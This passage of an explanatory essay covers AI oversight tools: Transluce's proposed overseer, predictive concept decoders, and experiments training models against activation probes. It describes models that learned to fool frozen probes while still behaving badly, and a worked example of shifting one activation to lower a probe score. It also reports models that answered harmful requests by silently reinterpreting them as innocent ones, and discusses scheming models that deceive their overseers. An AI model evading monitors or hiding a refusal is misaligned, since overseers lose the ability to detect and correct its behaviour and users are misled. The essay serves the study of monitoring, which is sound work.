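Transluce's proposed overseer would do a more ambitious version of the job Hubinger gave M, which was predicting the agent π. M learned only from observing what π did. Transluce's overseer would also learn how the subject model responds to changes in its prompt, activations or training data, so it should be better at predicting behaviour in new situations. The overseer is still a plan, and Transluce has set out which results it hopes to see at each size before building a larger version.

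*Predictive Concept Decoders* describes a system between a probe and a full overseer. One network compresses a model's activations into a short list of concepts, and another uses the list to answer questions about the model's behaviour. The two train together to make the answers accurate. Because the second network receives information about the activations only through the list, a person can see which concepts an answer was based on.

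None of these overseers automatically has all the trained model's knowledge. A probe on the live model has the most direct access to it, but can detect only what somebody has already learned to label. If the agent that copies most of a novel from an obscure book has different activations when it copies, a probe trained on known cases of copying might flag the novel even though no judge has read the book. The probe couldn't identify the book or detect whether the agent had also libelled someone. Transluce's overseer could in principle investigate both, but it would have to learn about the agent from outside, one experiment at a time. The probe comes closest to what Hubinger wanted from Amp(M) when the danger is known and there are plenty of labelled examples, and it uses a tiny fraction of the compute. A broad overseer that can also read activations looks more promising for dangers that nobody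 has thought to label, but no results yet show that it works.

### When the model trains against its detector

A reader of an earlier statement of Transluce's case objected that it seemed to assume that the model being overseen would cooperate. As a model becomes more capable, it might learn to deceive its overseer, even one that is superhuman at grading. Using the overseer only for audits would give the model fewer chances to learn this, but would also make the overseer less useful. The reply was that a sufficiently powerful overseer should catch a scheming model, and that the overseer can be much smaller than the model, so it is less likely to develop strange properties. The reply also expressed doubt about whether training on human feedback is the right way to align models in the long run.

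This reply isn't conclusive, because a powerful overseer can still have weaknesses that the model learns to exploit during training. The three-number probe shows how easily this can happen. The lie had activations of 2, −1 and 0.5, which gave z = 1. If training raises the third number to 1.5, z falls to −1 and the score drops to 0.27, even though the other two numbers haven't changed and the model may be telling the same lie. A new probe could still detect the lie by giving more weight to the first number, which remains much higher for the lie than for the honest reply.

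*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tested almost exactly this. The researchers trained models directly on probe scores, with a loss for each token of

max(0, 1 + z),

so the model had to push z down to −1 or below. This is riskier than FAR.AI's method, where the probe only influences the labels, because here the training algorithm can work out exactly how each activation affects the score.

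When the probe was frozen, the models learned to get low scores while continuing to behave badly. When the researchers instead updated the probe after every training step, using the current model's activations, behaviour improved. Models that had complied with harmful requests mostly stopped doing so, and a Qwen model became more honest on MASK. The models kept their general abilities in both cases, and a new probe trained afterwards could detect harmfulness or dishonesty about as well as one trained on the original model.

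The improvement wasn't always what a developer would have chosen. The models rarely refused harmful requests but often reinterpreted them as innocent ones. When asked how to make a bomb, one model gave a recipe for a "bomb dish" of chicken fajitas. The answer is harmless, but the user doesn't learn that the model has declined the request.

Training on outputs can also make a model harder to read with probes. In an earlier experiment, *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (Wehner and Fritz, 2025) used DPO to make a small Gemma model less toxic. Either a text classifier or a set of probes chose the preferred replies. The table gives the share of toxic replies after training and how well newly trained probes could detect toxicity.

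| What chose the preferred replies | Toxic replies | AUROC of new probes |
|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | 11% | 0.77 |
| One probe | 14% | 0.93 |
| Ten probes | 15% | 0.99 |

The original model's replies were toxic 23% of the time. The text classifier has an unfair advantage in the middle column, because it also decided which replies counted as toxic. The last column is more interesting, since toxicity was easiest to detect in the models trained on the probes' choices. Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO creates pressure to preserve the features that separate good replies from bad ones. They ran each version only once, on a model with a billion parameters, so the exact figures could easily change.

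These experiments suggest that a developer can train against an activation detector if the detector is updated as the model changes. This favours small detectors. Refitting a probe takes some labelled examples and fresh activations, while updating Transluce's overseer could mean repeating many of its billion experiments each time. But a refitted probe still needs correct labels, which people can supply for toxic comments and for lies that contradict a document. To label hidden goals, they would need confirmed examples of models that have them. A probe trained on the wrong examples might never find a hidden goal, even if it were refitted after every training step.
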